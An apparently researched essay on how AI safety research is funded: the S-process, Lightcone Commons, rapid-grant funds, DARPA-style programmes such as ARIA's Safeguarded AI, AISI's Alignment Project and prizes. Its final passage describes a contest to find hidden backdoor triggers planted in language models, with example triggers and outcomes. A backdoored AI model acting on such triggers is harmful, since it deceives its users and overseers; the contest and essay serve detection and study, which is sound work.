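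Habryka's main complaint about foundations concerns trust. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, quotes his argument that a foundation takes years to build, rarely attracts the best evaluators and often ends up with aims different from its donor's. Chen is more concerned with price and speed. He called grant funding "a command economy" in notes for a talk published by Manifund (2025), arguing that it is slow and restrictive and pays what work costs instead of what it is worth. He also complained of "funder chicken", where each donor holds back in the hope that another will pay.

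### How the S-process divides the money

Each judge draws a curve for every applicant, showing how much good each further dollar would do. The curves normally fall, because the first $100,000 might keep a team together while the tenth $100,000 might add very little. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) explains that judges revise their curves as they discuss the applicants. The judges then in effect take turns. On each turn, the software gives the next slice of one judge's money to the applicant for whom, by that judge's curves, it would now do the most good. Each grant moves the applicant along every judge's curve, so the other judges don't pay for the same thing again.

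Suppose a funder has $400,000 and splits it evenly between two judges, Ana and Ben. The applicants are a lab that tests AI models, a policy group and a lone theorist with an odd idea. The judges value each $100,000 as follows.

| Applicant | First $100,000 | Second $100,000 | Third $100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lab | Ana 10, Ben 7 | Ana 8, Ben 4 | Ana 5, Ben 2 |
| Policy group | Ana 9, Ben 6 | Ana 6, Ben 5 | Ana 3, Ben 2 |
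| Theorist | Ana 0, Ben 8 | Ana 0, Ben 7 | Ana 0, Ben 1 |

Ana goes first and gives $100,000 to the lab. Ben gives $100,000 to the theorist, a grant he values at 8, compared with 6 for the policy group. Ana then gives $100,000 to the policy group, because she values its first $100,000 at 9 and the lab's second at 8. Ben gives the theorist a second $100,000, which he values at 7. The theorist ends up with $200,000, and the lab and the policy group get $100,000 each.

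A committee that averaged the scores would have given the theorist nothing. The theorist's first $100,000 averages 4, while the lab's first two slices average 8.5 and 6 and the policy group's average 7.5 and 5.5. Those four slices use up the whole budget.

Ana can't stop Ben from funding the theorist, but the funder can limit how much he gives. If Ana controls $300,000 and Ben $100,000, the theorist gets only $100,000. At the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), the funder also draws curves for the judges, showing how much it values entrusting each further dollar to each of them, and can adjust the grants at the end. SFF wants a single enthusiastic judge to be able to fund a project. Its *SFF-2022-H1 S-Process recommendations announcement* (2022) describes the process as favouring projects that excite at least one judge over those that please everybody. SFF also gives some money to a simulated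 judge, the Synthetic Mean Recommender, which follows the average of all the curves.

The 2025 grants show both effects. FAR.AI was a consensus choice, with $676,000 of its $919,000 coming from the simulated judge. Three judges in one part of the round, the Freedom Track, supplied all but $46,000 of the $1,607,000 for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The rest may have given little because those three had already funded MIRI, rather than because they disliked it. Most of MIRI's money was a matching pledge, which SFF pays only as other donors give. Such pledges made up about 28% of everything SFF recommended that year.

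Other donors can use the same curves to see where the next dollar should go. For *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025), the Survival and Flourishing Fund reran the allocation with more money. METR, which measures what AI systems can do, would have received $220,000 of an extra $5 million and $1.21 million of an extra $15 million. Between the same two scenarios, the amount for SecureBio, a biosecurity group, would have risen only from $780,000 to $950,000, so the judges thought it would soon have enough.

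### The 2026 round and its disputes

In its 2026 main round, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) recommended $63.13 million across 115 grants, against an estimate of $14 million to $28 million, according to Manifund. This is SFF's first round with more than one funder, with Tallinn paying $34.10 million and Dustin Moskovitz $29.03 million. The overshoot is unusually large, but the fund's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* (2025) shows that SFF had already exceeded its estimate in every round since late 2022. Applicants would be wise not to plan around these estimates.

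The round had three tracks. The Main Track covered everything SFF cares about, the Freedom Track focused on preventing concentrations of authority, and the Fairness Track focused on using AI to help people who have little power. Shapira (2026) explained the tracks to possible applicants in *URGENT — Someone Is Funding YOU To Help Lower P(Doom) Right Now!* while serving as a judge.

| Who recommended the money | SFF's estimate | Recommended |
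|---|---|---|
| Main Track, six judges | $10m–$20m | $13.49m |
| Freedom Track, three judges | $2m–$4m | $31.22m |
| Fairness Track, three judges | $2m–$4m | $8.02m |
| Synthetic Mean Recommender | none | $10.40m |

Three people therefore directed half the money, or more than $10 million each on average. Tallinn and Moskovitz chose to trust them that much and can trust them less next time, which is the control that the S-process promises donors. But such concentration is odd in a system meant to spread out decisions. Something similar happened in 2025, when the Freedom judges directed $13.99 million, compared with the same estimate. They did not have to choose projects about freedom, because judges in every track can fund any eligible project.

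The judges work part-time, and one published a long complaint, *SFF is very suboptimal*, before the funders had made their decisions. SFF had told judges to expect 30 hours of work, but the required tasks alone took much longer. One task was to skim 150 to 200 applications in an hour, or about 20 seconds each. Judges also had to evaluate at least 50 applications, which would take the whole 30 hours at 36 minutes each. The complaining judge thinks he read none in full. Zvi Mowshowitz (2025), a blogger who has judged four SFF rounds, had already written in *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* that he couldn't seriously investigate every promising applicant even after working well beyond the required hours.

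Haste matters more here than in an ordinary committee, because the software uses whatever curve a judge has drawn. One experienced judge's curves at first implied that no applicant could make good use of more than $1.7 million. He changed some of them after the complaining judge objected. Many judges also left out what applicants could get from Good Ventures, and several may not have understood how the matching pledges worked. If so, the software will calculate a precise allocation from curves that don't match the judges' actual opinions. The complaining judge still thought that SFF's grants were moderately good and guessed, based partly on earlier rounds, that they probably achieved over half of what a better system could achieve with the same budget.

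Survival and Flourishing Corp (SFC), which runs the rounds, disputed some of this. It said that judges divided up the closer investigations and that the number of proposals had risen from about 120 to about 200 in a year. It also defended the long application form, saying a shorter one would attract more careless submissions. SFC conceded that its software wasn't consistently good enough, and found four cases in its edit log where the critic's notes had been reverted or cut short. Another judge from the round endorsed the whole complaint.

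A more serious dispute was about who makes the final decision. In September 2026 Ethan Ashkie, SFC's chief executive, said the process had "created confusion and uncertainty, backlash from some Evaluators, delays in grant decisions". SFC had also declined to handle some applications that judges wanted to fund. According to Manifund, SFC doesn't want to work with people who advocate violence, or to recommend work that would foreseeably inflame public debate about AI.

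SFC asked a panel of nine outside organisations for opinions on 30 to 35 contested grants. It says that the panel only advises, and that its earlier messages wrongly described the panel as able to approve or veto grants. Four members are publicly known, and three of those (the Center for AI Safety, FAR.AI and the Foundation for American Innovation) received SFF money in 2025. Past grantees are an awkward choice to judge other people's grants, though their advice may have been honest.

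In October, SFF withdrew its recommendation for the alignment researcher John Wentworth, saying that some of his public statements were contrary to its values. He had already received an earlier, faster grant. Donors are entitled to refuse a grant for such reasons, but applicants who persuade a judge must still satisfy SFC and the funders, whose objections may have little to do with research.

### Lightcone Commons: the same method with more donors

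The judge who complained hoped that SFF's funders would switch to Habryka's new system if it proved better. Tallinn and Moskovitz are funding the new system's first round. Applicants answer four questions and can edit their answers after submitting. Donors can see the applications and nearly all the evaluations before committing anything. They can then follow an evaluator, choose projects themselves or leave.

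Lightcone Commons also has an answer to funder chicken. According to its *The commons without the tragedy*, donors who want to fund the same project split the bill in proportion to their giving that round. If one donor is giving $10 million and another $5 million, they pay $200,000 and $100,000 towards a $300,000 project, so neither gains much by waiting for the other to pay first. A donor could still understate their interest in a project. Mowshowitz, who is also an evaluator here, concedes that people can game the system somewhat, but thinks they would be too obvious about it to get far.

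Donors pay a fee equal to 5% of their grants, including 2% of the grants that goes to the evaluators they follow. If the whole first round of about $45 million passed through the fifteen evaluators, they would earn an average of $60,000 each. That should buy more careful work than a request for 30 hours, but it also gives evaluators a reason to encourage donors to spend more and to defer to their judgment.

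The first round's grants are now decided. At launch, Habryka had expected $15 million to $25 million, so the $45 million suggests that donors like the idea, though it isn't evidence that the grants are good. One recipient, the forecasting company Manifold Markets, has announced that it received $275,000. Lightcone Commons planned two months between the deadline and recommendations, compared with SFF's five, and hopes to run monthly rounds. Some people can make urgent grants on their own authority before the next round, which then repays them from the first money it allocates to the project.

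### Budgets for individuals and quick small grants

SFF's own fast route is Speculation Grants. About 40 "Speculators" each have a budget of $400,000 to $500,000 and can approve grants without waiting for the main round. They approved over $8 million in April and May 2026. A Speculation Grant also guarantees that the main-round judges can consider the applicant, and SFF says over 95% of the applications evaluated in past rounds had received one. Applicants therefore usually need a Speculator's approval to reach the main round, and figures for that round leave out those the Speculators turned away.

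In 2025 the later judges mostly agreed with these quick decisions. Speculators had paid out about $6.7 million to organisations in the round, and only $0.59 million of that exceeded what the round later recommended for them. This is a weak check, though, because the judges could know about the earlier grants and Speculators had already selected nearly every applicant the judges saw.

| Source of grants | Who decides | Size | Time to decide | Applications funded |
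|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFF main round, 2026 | Twelve judges and two funders | $549,000 on average | Five months | 115 grants from about 200 proposals, after screening |
| Manifund | One regrantor, or any donor | $42,000 per project on average, up to $500,000 | Sometimes days | No reliable figure |
| BlueDot Rapid Grants | BlueDot | About $3,000 on average, up to $20,000 | Five days on average | No reliable figure |
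| BlueDot Career Transition Grants | BlueDot | About $59,000 on average, up to $200,000 | 12 days on average | No reliable figure |
| grantmaking.ai | Reviewers, in one round | $30,303 on average | No reliable figure | 33 of 581, or 5.7% |

Manifund's regrantors work much like the Speculators, except that proposals and grants are public. About 167 projects received $7.05 million in the first ten months of 2026. One regrantor, Marcus Abramovitch, runs a $500,000 fund on the platform and aims to answer within a week. Public proposals let strangers add information or money, but they are a poor fit for confidential work.

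BlueDot makes grants quickly, but without many judges. By November 2026 it had made 1,181 rapid grants worth $3.5 million, and in late October it was making about six a day. Applications take around 15 minutes. Careful investigation would be wasteful for grants this small, because if it took 20 hours at $75 an hour, it would cost $1,500, half the average rapid grant. That argument is weaker for BlueDot's career grants, which help people move into AI safety or biosecurity full-time and can reach $200,000. Coefficient Giving, a large funder of BlueDot, handed its own career funding over to BlueDot in September, so applicants haven't gained an independent source of money.

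The website grantmaking.ai, part of Manifund, gave out $1 million from the donor Anton Makiievskyi in a round that closed in July. Organisers screened out 143 of the 581 applications, and reviewers endorsed 91. At least 58 endorsed projects got nothing. Funding them at the average grant size would have cost less than $1.8 million, which is cheap if the reviewers were right about them. No second round has been announced.

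In August 2026, EA Funds closed its Long-Term Future Fund, the longest-running fund of this kind. The fund had made more than 820 grants since 2017, worth just under $35 million, many of them to individual researchers. It gave $5 million to $6 million a year until 2024 but only $1.2 million in 2025. The departing managers partly blamed institutional friction over grants to individuals, companies and projects close to policy. Small grants can therefore take little work to judge and still be hard for a charity to make. A successor, the Transformative AI Fund, starts with one full-time employee and about $0.9 million. Most of the rest of the old fund's money is going to existing applicants through Lightcone Commons.

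### Whether more judges make better choices

SFF has funded some well-known organisations. Estonian World's *Estonian tech pioneer Jaan Tallinn named to the TIME100 Philanthropy list* (2026) mentions METR and Epoch AI among more than 300 projects Tallinn has funded through SFF. But SFF recommended only $548,000 for METR in 2025, most of it as a matching pledge, so it can't take much credit for METR's work that year. Nobody seems to have compared the results of S-process grants with those of a foundation's grants.

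The S-process at least produces the data for such a test. SFF publishes how much each track recommended for every project, and the software holds the individual curves. In a few years, a reviewer who didn't know the votes could compare projects that one judge loved with projects that most judges mildly liked. If the first group contained more great successes, SFF's trust in enthusiastic judges would look justified.

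Adding independent judges gives an excellent but strange project a better chance of being funded. If it has a 20% chance of winning over any one judge, the chance that at least one of twelve backs it is 93%. But a harmful project with a 5% chance of fooling each judge would also find a backer 46% of the time. Philosophers call this problem the unilateralist's curse, in which the most optimistic person decides for everyone because anyone can act alone.

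Relying on enthusiastic judges is a reasonable gamble for most research, because the worst result is wasted money. It is much less reasonable for a project that might publish a dangerous technique or set off a political backlash, since a mistake would harm people outside the process. Those projects need someone who can veto them. SFC tried to fill that role in 2026, but it started partway through a round and didn't make the rules clear.

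The 93% figure also depends on the judges thinking independently. If the twelve represent only three points of view, the strange project's chance drops to 49% (and the harmful one's to 14%). The pool of judges is small. Mowshowitz and Nate Soares judged for SFF in 2025 and are now Lightcone Commons evaluators. The blogger Scott Alexander is also a Lightcone Commons evaluator, and he announced in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 428* that he would help evaluate SFF's 2026 applications. Habryka evaluates for Lightcone Commons too, and SFF recommended $1.3 million for his organisation in 2025. An applicant whom SFF rejects may face several of the same judges at the next fund.

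Judges with other interests make different choices. In 2025 the Fairness Track's judges recommended $195,000 for the AI & Democracy Foundation and $170,000 for a responsible-AI lab at Cornell University, neither of which got anything from the other tracks. But those judges directed only 5% of that round and 13% of the 2026 round. Lightcone Commons lets donors bring their own evaluators, which could broaden the pool of evaluators if the new donors know people outside it.

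## Programmes run by a director with a budget and milestones: the DARPA model

A programme director at an agency like DARPA picks a technical goal, writes a programme to reach it, finds teams to do the parts, and can stop or redirect any of them along the way. An S-process judge, by contrast, chooses among projects that other people thought up and has little say after the money goes out.

Azoulay, Fuchs, Goldstein and Kearney describe the model in *Funding Breakthrough Research* (2019). The agency hires experts from universities or companies as directors for a few years each, and keeps its rules light enough for them to act quickly. A director usually backs several teams that try different routes to the same goal, sets milestones for each, and moves money from teams that miss their milestones to teams that meet them. A foundation's grantmaker may also suggest projects and attach milestones,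 but seldom designs a set of projects to fit together.

Azoulay and his co-authors recommend the DARPA model for research with a practical mission, on a technology early in its development, in a field where existing funders and companies are leaving good opportunities unused. Much of AI safety meets those conditions. But a director also needs a goal concrete enough to tell whether a team is getting closer to it, and only some AI safety research has one. For example, a team can conclusively check a proof that a piece of software has no exploitable bugs of a certain kind, but nobody has an equally good test of whether a theory of alignment is half finished.

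### What the power to stop a project is worth

Suppose a director funds ten teams. Each needs $1 million for a first stage and $2 million for the rest, and two of the ten would succeed if funded to the end. Funding all ten to the end costs $30 million, or $15 million per success. If the director recognises six of the eight failures after the first stage and stops funding them, the programme spends $10 million on first stages and $8 million on the remaining four teams, which comes to $9 million per success.

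Directors will sometimes stop a good team as well. If a director stops one of the two good teams along with the six bad ones, the programme spends $16 million and has one success, which is slightly worse value than stopping nobody. Stopping teams at random would always be worse than stopping none, because the money spent on the stopped teams' first stages would be wasted. The saving therefore depends on how well a director can judge teams from their early results, which is much easier when they are building a battery than when they are developing a theory.

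The best data on how directors use this power come from ARPA-E, the Advanced Research Projects Agency–Energy, which the US government set up in 2009 on DARPA's pattern. In *Know when to fold 'em*, Goldstein and Kearney (2020) used the agency's internal records to study how staff managed projects already under way. Staff could abandon a project, or shrink or extend its budget or timeline. They made changes often, especially to timelines, and reacted more strongly to poor performance than to good. Projects they had cut were less likely to produce results in the short term than other projects that ended up about the same size.

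That could be because staff were cutting the weaker projects, or because the cuts themselves did the damage, since a team that loses a year will publish less. Goldstein and Kearney conclude that active management, combined with a willingness to take big risks at the start, can make public research funding more productive. Their data show that staff used the power, mostly on projects in trouble, but not that the agency got more research for its money. Showing that would require comparing its projects with similar ones that weren't actively managed.

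### Whether ARPA-E's start-ups did better

*Patenting and business outcomes for cleantech startups funded by ARPA-E* (Goldstein, Doblinger and colleagues, 2020) came closer to a comparison of that kind by setting the 25 start-ups that ARPA-E funded in 2010 against the rest of a list of 1,287 young American clean-technology firms. Firms that ARPA-E had rejected but officially "encouraged" were especially useful for comparison because they had probably come close to winning. So were firms with grants from an older Department of Energy office, which awarded money in a more traditional way.

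Goldstein and colleagues measured innovation by patents. They found that the ARPA-E start-ups patented about twice as fast as similar firms, after allowing for each firm's age, branch of the industry, and earlier patents and venture capital. In the most careful version of the analysis, which used only 238 closely matched firms, the likely range was 1.5 to 3.2 times as fast. The near-misses and the older office's firms did not have this advantage. This makes it less likely that the advantage arose only because ambitious firms apply to ARPA-E, or that any government grant would have done as well.

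Commercial results were less impressive. The researchers looked at venture capital raised up to 2017, survival to 2019, and whether a firm was bought or listed on a stock exchange. ARPA-E's firms did better than rejected applicants on these measures, but not detectably better than other similar firms. With only 25 winners, the estimates were imprecise. For venture capital, plausible effects ranged from 30% less than similar firms to about five times as much.

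Nobody can say how much of the patenting advantage came from ARPA-E's help and how much from its choice of firms. Over half the winners already had a patent and over half already had private investment, compared with 38% and 18% of the near-misses. The regressions control for those differences, but a director may also notice talent that the data don't capture. Goldstein and colleagues cite an earlier study which found that the director's own judgement influenced ARPA-E's funding decisions more than outside reviewers' scores did. *Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds* compares the projects that ARPA-E's directors picked with those that peer review would have picked. If directors are good at spotting strong teams, that also supports the model, but it would be a reason to hire directors with good judgement and little evidence that milestones help.

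An ARPA-E spokesperson complained, in Physics Today's *ARPA–E can’t reach the promised land alone*, that the study left out start-ups that grew out of university research the agency had sponsored. Goldstein, one of the study's researchers, argued that ordinary commercial results are good news because people expect high-risk projects to do worse. Her argument is fair if ARPA-E's firms were the riskier ones, but that isn't obvious, because they started with more patents and more investors than the applicants the agency turned away.

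### ARIA's Safeguarded AI

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is Britain's copy of DARPA. Its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme began in mid-2024 and is due to end in late 2027. The programme's first director was David Dalrymple, a software engineer who goes by "davidad". He wanted to make it possible to give a powerful AI system a dangerous job, such as balancing an electricity grid, with a mathematical guarantee that it would not cause a disaster.

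To get such a guarantee, engineers write a mathematical model of the grid and a specification of what they will accept, for example a ceiling on how much the AI may raise the chance of a blackout compared with doing nothing. The AI produces a way of running the grid along with a certificate, a mathematical object that can exist only if the specification holds. One classic certificate assigns a number to every state of the system and shows that the number always falls, much as a ball rolling around a bowl sinks until it settles. An AI may need an enormous search to find a certificate for a real grid, but a small, simple program can check it, so people can use the result without trusting the AI.

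They do have to trust the model and the specification. If the engineers left out a way for the grid to fail, the grid may still fail even though the proof is valid. Nora Ammann accepts this in *Safeguarded AI*, the revised plan she published in May 2026 after succeeding davidad as director. As AI takes over the proofs, she expects trust to depend increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, which people will have to inspect carefully.

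Davidad's larger hope was that working examples might lead governments to agree that nobody should deploy powerful AI except through a "gatekeeper" of this kind. The programme originally had three parts, and two of them have since changed greatly.

| Part | Original plan | By November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tooling | Mathematical languages for describing real systems, and software for writing and checking proofs about them | Wider scope and £18m more |
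| Machine learning | £18m for one nonprofit to develop AI that could use the tools | Cancelled |
| Applications | Products for fields such as energy, clinical trials and telecoms | First projects run to their planned end; new money goes to cybersecurity |

The tooling teams do four kinds of work. Theorists are looking for a common language to describe systems as different as a computer chip and an epidemic. Software engineers are building a database that can reject entries without a valid proof. A third group designs ways for people to question and correct specifications, and social scientists study who should decide how much risk is acceptable.

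HASH, a start-up that is one of the application teams, interviewed more than 80 people who work in drug supply chains, built mathematical models of how those chains operate, and is now testing uses with companies, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*.

For the machine-learning part, ARIA paid up to five teams to spend three and a half months writing full proposals for a single £18 million grant. Besides technical skill, the winner would need "highly robust governance mechanisms" to keep its decisions in line with the programme's mission. Under the terms in ARIA (2025), it would have reported against milestones until the end of 2027.

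### Why ARIA changed course

Nobody won the £18 million, for which applications were due on 1 October 2025. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), davidad says that shortly before the deadline he told two colleagues he would probably select none of the applicants. One of them, ARIA's chief technology officer, asked why they didn't stop immediately. Davidad had not realised he could, but he agreed, and the chief executive approved when they called.

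His reason was that commercial AI had improved faster than he expected when he designed the programme. Each of the last four or five leading models had surprised him, and METR's measurements supported his impression. A specialist team would therefore spend two years and £18 million on abilities that he now expected to "come online soon by default", whereas ARIA programmes are supposed to pursue things that are unlikely to happen without ARIA. Later results have tended to support him. Ammann cites an Epoch AI test in which Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line program for biologists without help, which Epoch estimated would take a human engineer 2 to 17 weeks.

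ARIA had also wanted the cancelled grant to fund an organisation with unusually strict governance to develop this kind of AI. Better commercial models provide the missing ability but not that governance.

ARIA next changed the applications part of the programme, dropping a planned second call for projects in fields such as energy. It had wanted to demonstrate a safer way of offering AI than an open chat service, on the hypothesis that companies might not make the riskiest models openly available. According to ARIA, the pace of progress had proved that hypothesis wrong. Ammann adds that an international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely to arrive in time, so the programme now tries to make society more resilient.

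The first application is cybersecurity, where the main precedent is HACMS, a DARPA programme that Kathleen Fisher led before she became ARIA's chief executive. Its teams proved that pieces of software, including the core of an operating system, had their intended security properties. The software then withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real machines, including a crewed helicopter. Proofs on that scale took a great deal of human labour, and the amount needed rose steeply as systems got bigger. ARIA is betting that AI can now do most of that work. Davidad's favourite first target was a firewall proven to be secure, which would protect power grids and water systems that communicate over the internet.

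ARIA now invites "blue teams" to build such components in eight-week sprints, and a central "red team" will attack each one. This follows the DARPA model closely, with short stages, a hard test, and a director who can decline to fund the next stage. ARIA reviews proposals every quarter, says it may fund nobody in a given quarter, and promised the first applicants an answer on 30 November 2026. An earlier call in the same field closed on 1 July, and in November ARIA still said it would name the winners. About two-thirds of the programme's time has passed, and most of the demonstrations that Ammann counts as success are still to come.

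The new plan is easier to defend than the old one, but it has a different purpose. The old plan was meant to govern when anyone could deploy a powerful AI system, while the new one is mainly meant to prove that what AI produces, especially software, is sound. Both count as AI safety in the broad sense, but the new plan does much less to restrain dangerous AI for the same £59 million.

### AI Forge

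AI Forge, the American programme for university teams, has DARPA's name and pace but no single director. DARPA and the National Science Foundation launched it in June 2026 with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST. In the report that opened the programme, DARPA (2026) argued that companies neglect some of the problems that matter most to the armed forces because solving them brings no quick profit. One example is AI that acts faster than people can supervise in life-or-death situations. DARPA's *AI Forge* hypothesises that shared early research on these problems will help industry and federal agencies adopt AI sooner. That goal is different from preventing harm, though more reliable systems would serve both.

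Research teams apply through their universities. *About AI Forge*, on the website that the software firm GovSignals runs for the programme, sets out the steps. Each university may submit one abstract of up to five pages per round. A Governing Council chooses which teams to invite to a Pitch Day, then picks the winners. Teams estimate their computing needs separately from the rest of the budget. At the end of the year they demonstrate their results to the council, and they are expected to release the work under open-source licences.

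Under these rules, a university with five good groups has to choose between them before the council sees anything, so its administrators become unofficial judges. Only US citizens and permanent residents may lead or co-lead a project, which excludes many leading AI researchers at American universities from those roles. The published steps include no point between the award and the final demonstration at which the council could stop or redirect a team, so it makes its big decisions at the start, much as a grant committee does.

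Despite the military framing, the second round's questions are close to the concerns of AI safety researchers. GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security* lists nine challenges, including how to predict failures before they happen, keep agents within the limits people set, control AI systems that run research on their own, and check scientific results from systems that know more than the experts. Other challenges concern keeping a military mission going while an enemy attacks its AI.

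In August 2026, soon after the launch, GovSignals listed 129 participating institutions but no active projects or published outcomes. Abstracts for the second round were due on 6 November, according to Manifund, and the organisers expect a new round about every six months.

### An open call for alignment research

For its Alignment Project, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) asked researchers in any discipline for their own ideas instead of commissioning the parts of one plan. It received 800-odd applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, according to AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*.

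Staff first scored every application on relevance, feasibility, innovation, the strength of the team and whether anyone could act on the results. Only about one in eight got through. Most rejections came at this first stage, when there was the least to read. AISI's staff then helped the shortlisted applicants improve their research plans, their budgets and their account of how the work would reduce risk, as a foundation's grantmakers do. But separate expert reviewers and a moderation board assessed the full proposals, and 60 of the 101 won funding.

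| | Safeguarded AI | AI Forge | Alignment Project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the direction | The programme director | Government agencies, with set challenges | The applicants, within alignment |
| Who chooses the teams | The programme director | A Governing Council | Expert reviewers and a moderation board |
| Who can apply | Universities, companies and nonprofits | US universities and military academies | Researchers in any discipline |
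| Typical award | Varies; the largest planned was £18m | About $1.5m for one year | £50,000 to £1m |

The winners are more varied than one director would probably choose. The economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are studying, among other things, whether designing what an AI system remembers and forgets could help people control it. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are testing a training method whose outcome follows a known probability distribution, which might make trained models more predictable. LawZero, the nonprofit founded by the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, is building a system in which one component proposes explanations and another checks them. Bengio was the scientific director of Safeguarded AI when ARIA was planning the machine-learning grant.

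The 60 projects received about £450,000 each on average. The drawback of funding such a variety of projects is that nobody is responsible for combining their results. If two projects need each other's methods, the researchers will have to notice this themselves.

OpenAI gave £5.6 million of the £27 million pool, about a fifth. Some partners support projects in their own countries. *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* (Brooks, 2026) reports that the Canadian research organisation CIFAR is funding four Canadian projects at $165,000 each (presumably Canadian dollars) for a year, with a possible second. Such conditions make the pool less flexible than a single budget of the same size.

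When AISI announced the winners early in 2026, it said applications for the next round would open in the summer. By August, AISI's *The Alignment Project* stated that the institute was "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026", though it expected to offer other academic grants. AISI gave no reason. The change matters because an open call works partly by persuading people outside the field to turn their attention to alignment. An economist who spent weeks on an application and narrowly missed now has no second round in which to submit a better one, and the winners can't count on a renewal.

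### Objections to copying DARPA

DARPA's famous successes are weak evidence for the model, although most arguments for it start from them, above all from the early network that grew into the internet. An agency that has funded risky projects since 1958 would have a few major successes even if its method were ordinary, and people forget the programmes that failed. Some of the successes, such as DARPA's vehicle and cyber competitions, came from prizes instead. HACMS, which ARIA cites, is good evidence that verified software can resist attack, and that is enough for ARIA's technical plan. But it is also weak evidence of how often such programmes succeed, since estimating that would require a count of all DARPA's attempts at software verification.

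The ARPA-E research avoids this problem because Goldstein and colleagues began with every start-up the agency funded in one year, including those that have since been forgotten. Their finding of twice as many patents is a substantial effect if ARPA-E caused it, but it is much more modest than an achievement like the internet.

Dependence on one person is a weakness, but it can also let a programme change course quickly, as Safeguarded AI shows. A committee would probably have awarded the £18 million, since the programme had already advertised the grant and paid teams to prepare for it. Davidad and three colleagues cancelled it within a few conversations. But the programme needed such a large correction because it had followed one person's forecast of AI progress so closely. The tooling work still rests on a bet that category theory, a very abstract branch of mathematics about how structures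 fit together, can provide the common language. Ammann had helped to run the programme since before it began, so her appointment avoided disruption but made it less likely that the bet would be re-examined.

Defenders reply that the model relies on one person's judgement by design, because committees tend to reject ideas that divide them. Directors also serve limited terms, which limits the damage a bad one can do. These are good arguments for an agency with dozens of directors, whose mistakes will partly cancel out, but AI safety has only a handful of such programmes. For the price of Safeguarded AI, a funder could run two programmes of about £30 million each, under directors who disagree with each other, and be less exposed to either director's mistakes.

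The lack of a customer may be the most serious problem. When a DARPA project works, the US armed forces can buy the result, and they know what they need. ARPA-E has no such buyer, and its start-ups had plenty of inventions but no clear commercial advantage. According to the University of Cambridge, researchers concluded that the agency's support doesn't by itself get firms across the "valley of death" between their first funding and their first revenue. AI safety research could easily likewise produce methods that experts admire but no developer adopts.

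Both new programmes have tried to find users for their research. AI Forge lists the US Army, Navy, Air Force and Cyber Command among its government sponsors, so there is demand for its results, at least where military needs and public safety coincide. ARIA asks its cybersecurity teams for a credible route to real use, and the operators of power grids and water systems have good reason to want software that attackers can't break.

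Davidad also expects the leading AI companies to want ARIA's tools, because a proof checker is very useful for training models. It checks whether a model's code is correct in every case, and is much harder to cheat than a set of sample tests. ARIA plans to release the tools free, so the companies could use them to train models that are better at mathematics and programming. He calls this a win-win, since better models would make the tools more valuable. But public money for AI safety would then also help make the most powerful systems more capable. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much of the extra ability is used to prove that software is safe.

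## Prizes announced before the work is done

A programme director has to choose which teams to back, whereas someone offering an inducement prize chooses only what result to pay for and how much to offer, and anyone may then try to produce it. Delaney (2026), in *AI safety prizes*, thinks prizes work well when nobody can predict the winner, since a funder who knows which team will succeed can give it a grant instead. The result should also be easy to check, and the topic should benefit from publicity, because fame can attract more effort than the money alone would justify.

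The Netflix Prize met all these conditions. Netflix offered $1 million for an algorithm that improved its predictions of customers' film ratings by a set margin. It could score every entry automatically against test ratings, so it didn't need to judge anyone's credentials. Three years later, three teams combined their efforts and won.

Supporters of prizes think AI safety has similar goals. A funder may know it wants a cheap way to stop thieves copying a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) but not know which security researchers could provide one. If the prize were large enough, private investors might look for promising teams and pay their costs in return for a share of the winnings. But they would choose teams for their chance of winning, so a badly chosen goal would waste the investors' money as well as the funder's.

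Delaney also argues that prizes suit donors whose wealth is growing quickly, as it may be for people with shares in AI companies. He thinks paying later could easily make their money go more than twice as far. A reader replied that this is true only if the donor expects higher returns than the entrants do. For example, the break-even reward for the $2 million project with a 20% chance of success rises to $13.3 million if the team waits three years for payment and its capital costs 10% a year. A donor whose shares will double in that time needs to set aside about $6.7 million today and has a one in five chance of paying it out. The prize therefore costs an average of $1.3 million in today's money, a third less than a $2 million grant. If the team's investors could have bought the same shares, they would want their money to double too, and the saving would disappear.

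Researchers may also find AI companies' money easier to accept as a prize than as a grant. Some worry about how it would look to take a grant from an AI company's leaders. Delaney thinks a prize with clear criteria and independent judges would reduce that worry, though not remove it.

### Saying exactly what the prize is for

Entrants work towards the written criterion, which may differ from what the funder wanted. If there is an easy way to meet the criterion without solving the problem, a large prize gives entrants a strong reason to find it. This risk is more serious for some goals than for others.

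Prizes are probably easiest to design for hardware. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI progress, has argued for modifying data centres so that they can run AI models but not train new ones. Delaney suggests a prize for a working device that meets set standards of cost and quality. A funder can measure the price of a device and how much it slows the chips. But a device could pass a simple test by blocking only the training programs that the judges use. The rules would therefore have to require a test in which experts try to train a model despite the device, and set how much time and equipment they get.

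In interpretability, an organiser can hide the answer inside a model and ask people to find it. *Takeaways from the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges* describes a small image-recognition network trained on a secret rule. The network had to label an image 1 if it was very similar to or very different from one particular picture, and 0 otherwise. The solution identified the rule and explained how the network followed it. Because the rule was set before the contest, there was little room to dispute whether the solution was right.

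Larger models make this harder. In February 2026 the trading firm Jane Street and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel offered $50,000 for finding backdoors, hidden triggers that make a model behave very differently, in three large language models. The contest also included a smaller warm-up model. *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*, an entrant's account, gives the official results. About 15 people solved the warm-up, where the first 15 digits of pi made the model recite the golden ratio. Three people fully solved the first main model, which computed the next step of the Game of Life, a simple grid simulation, when given a starting board. Nobody fully solved the other two.

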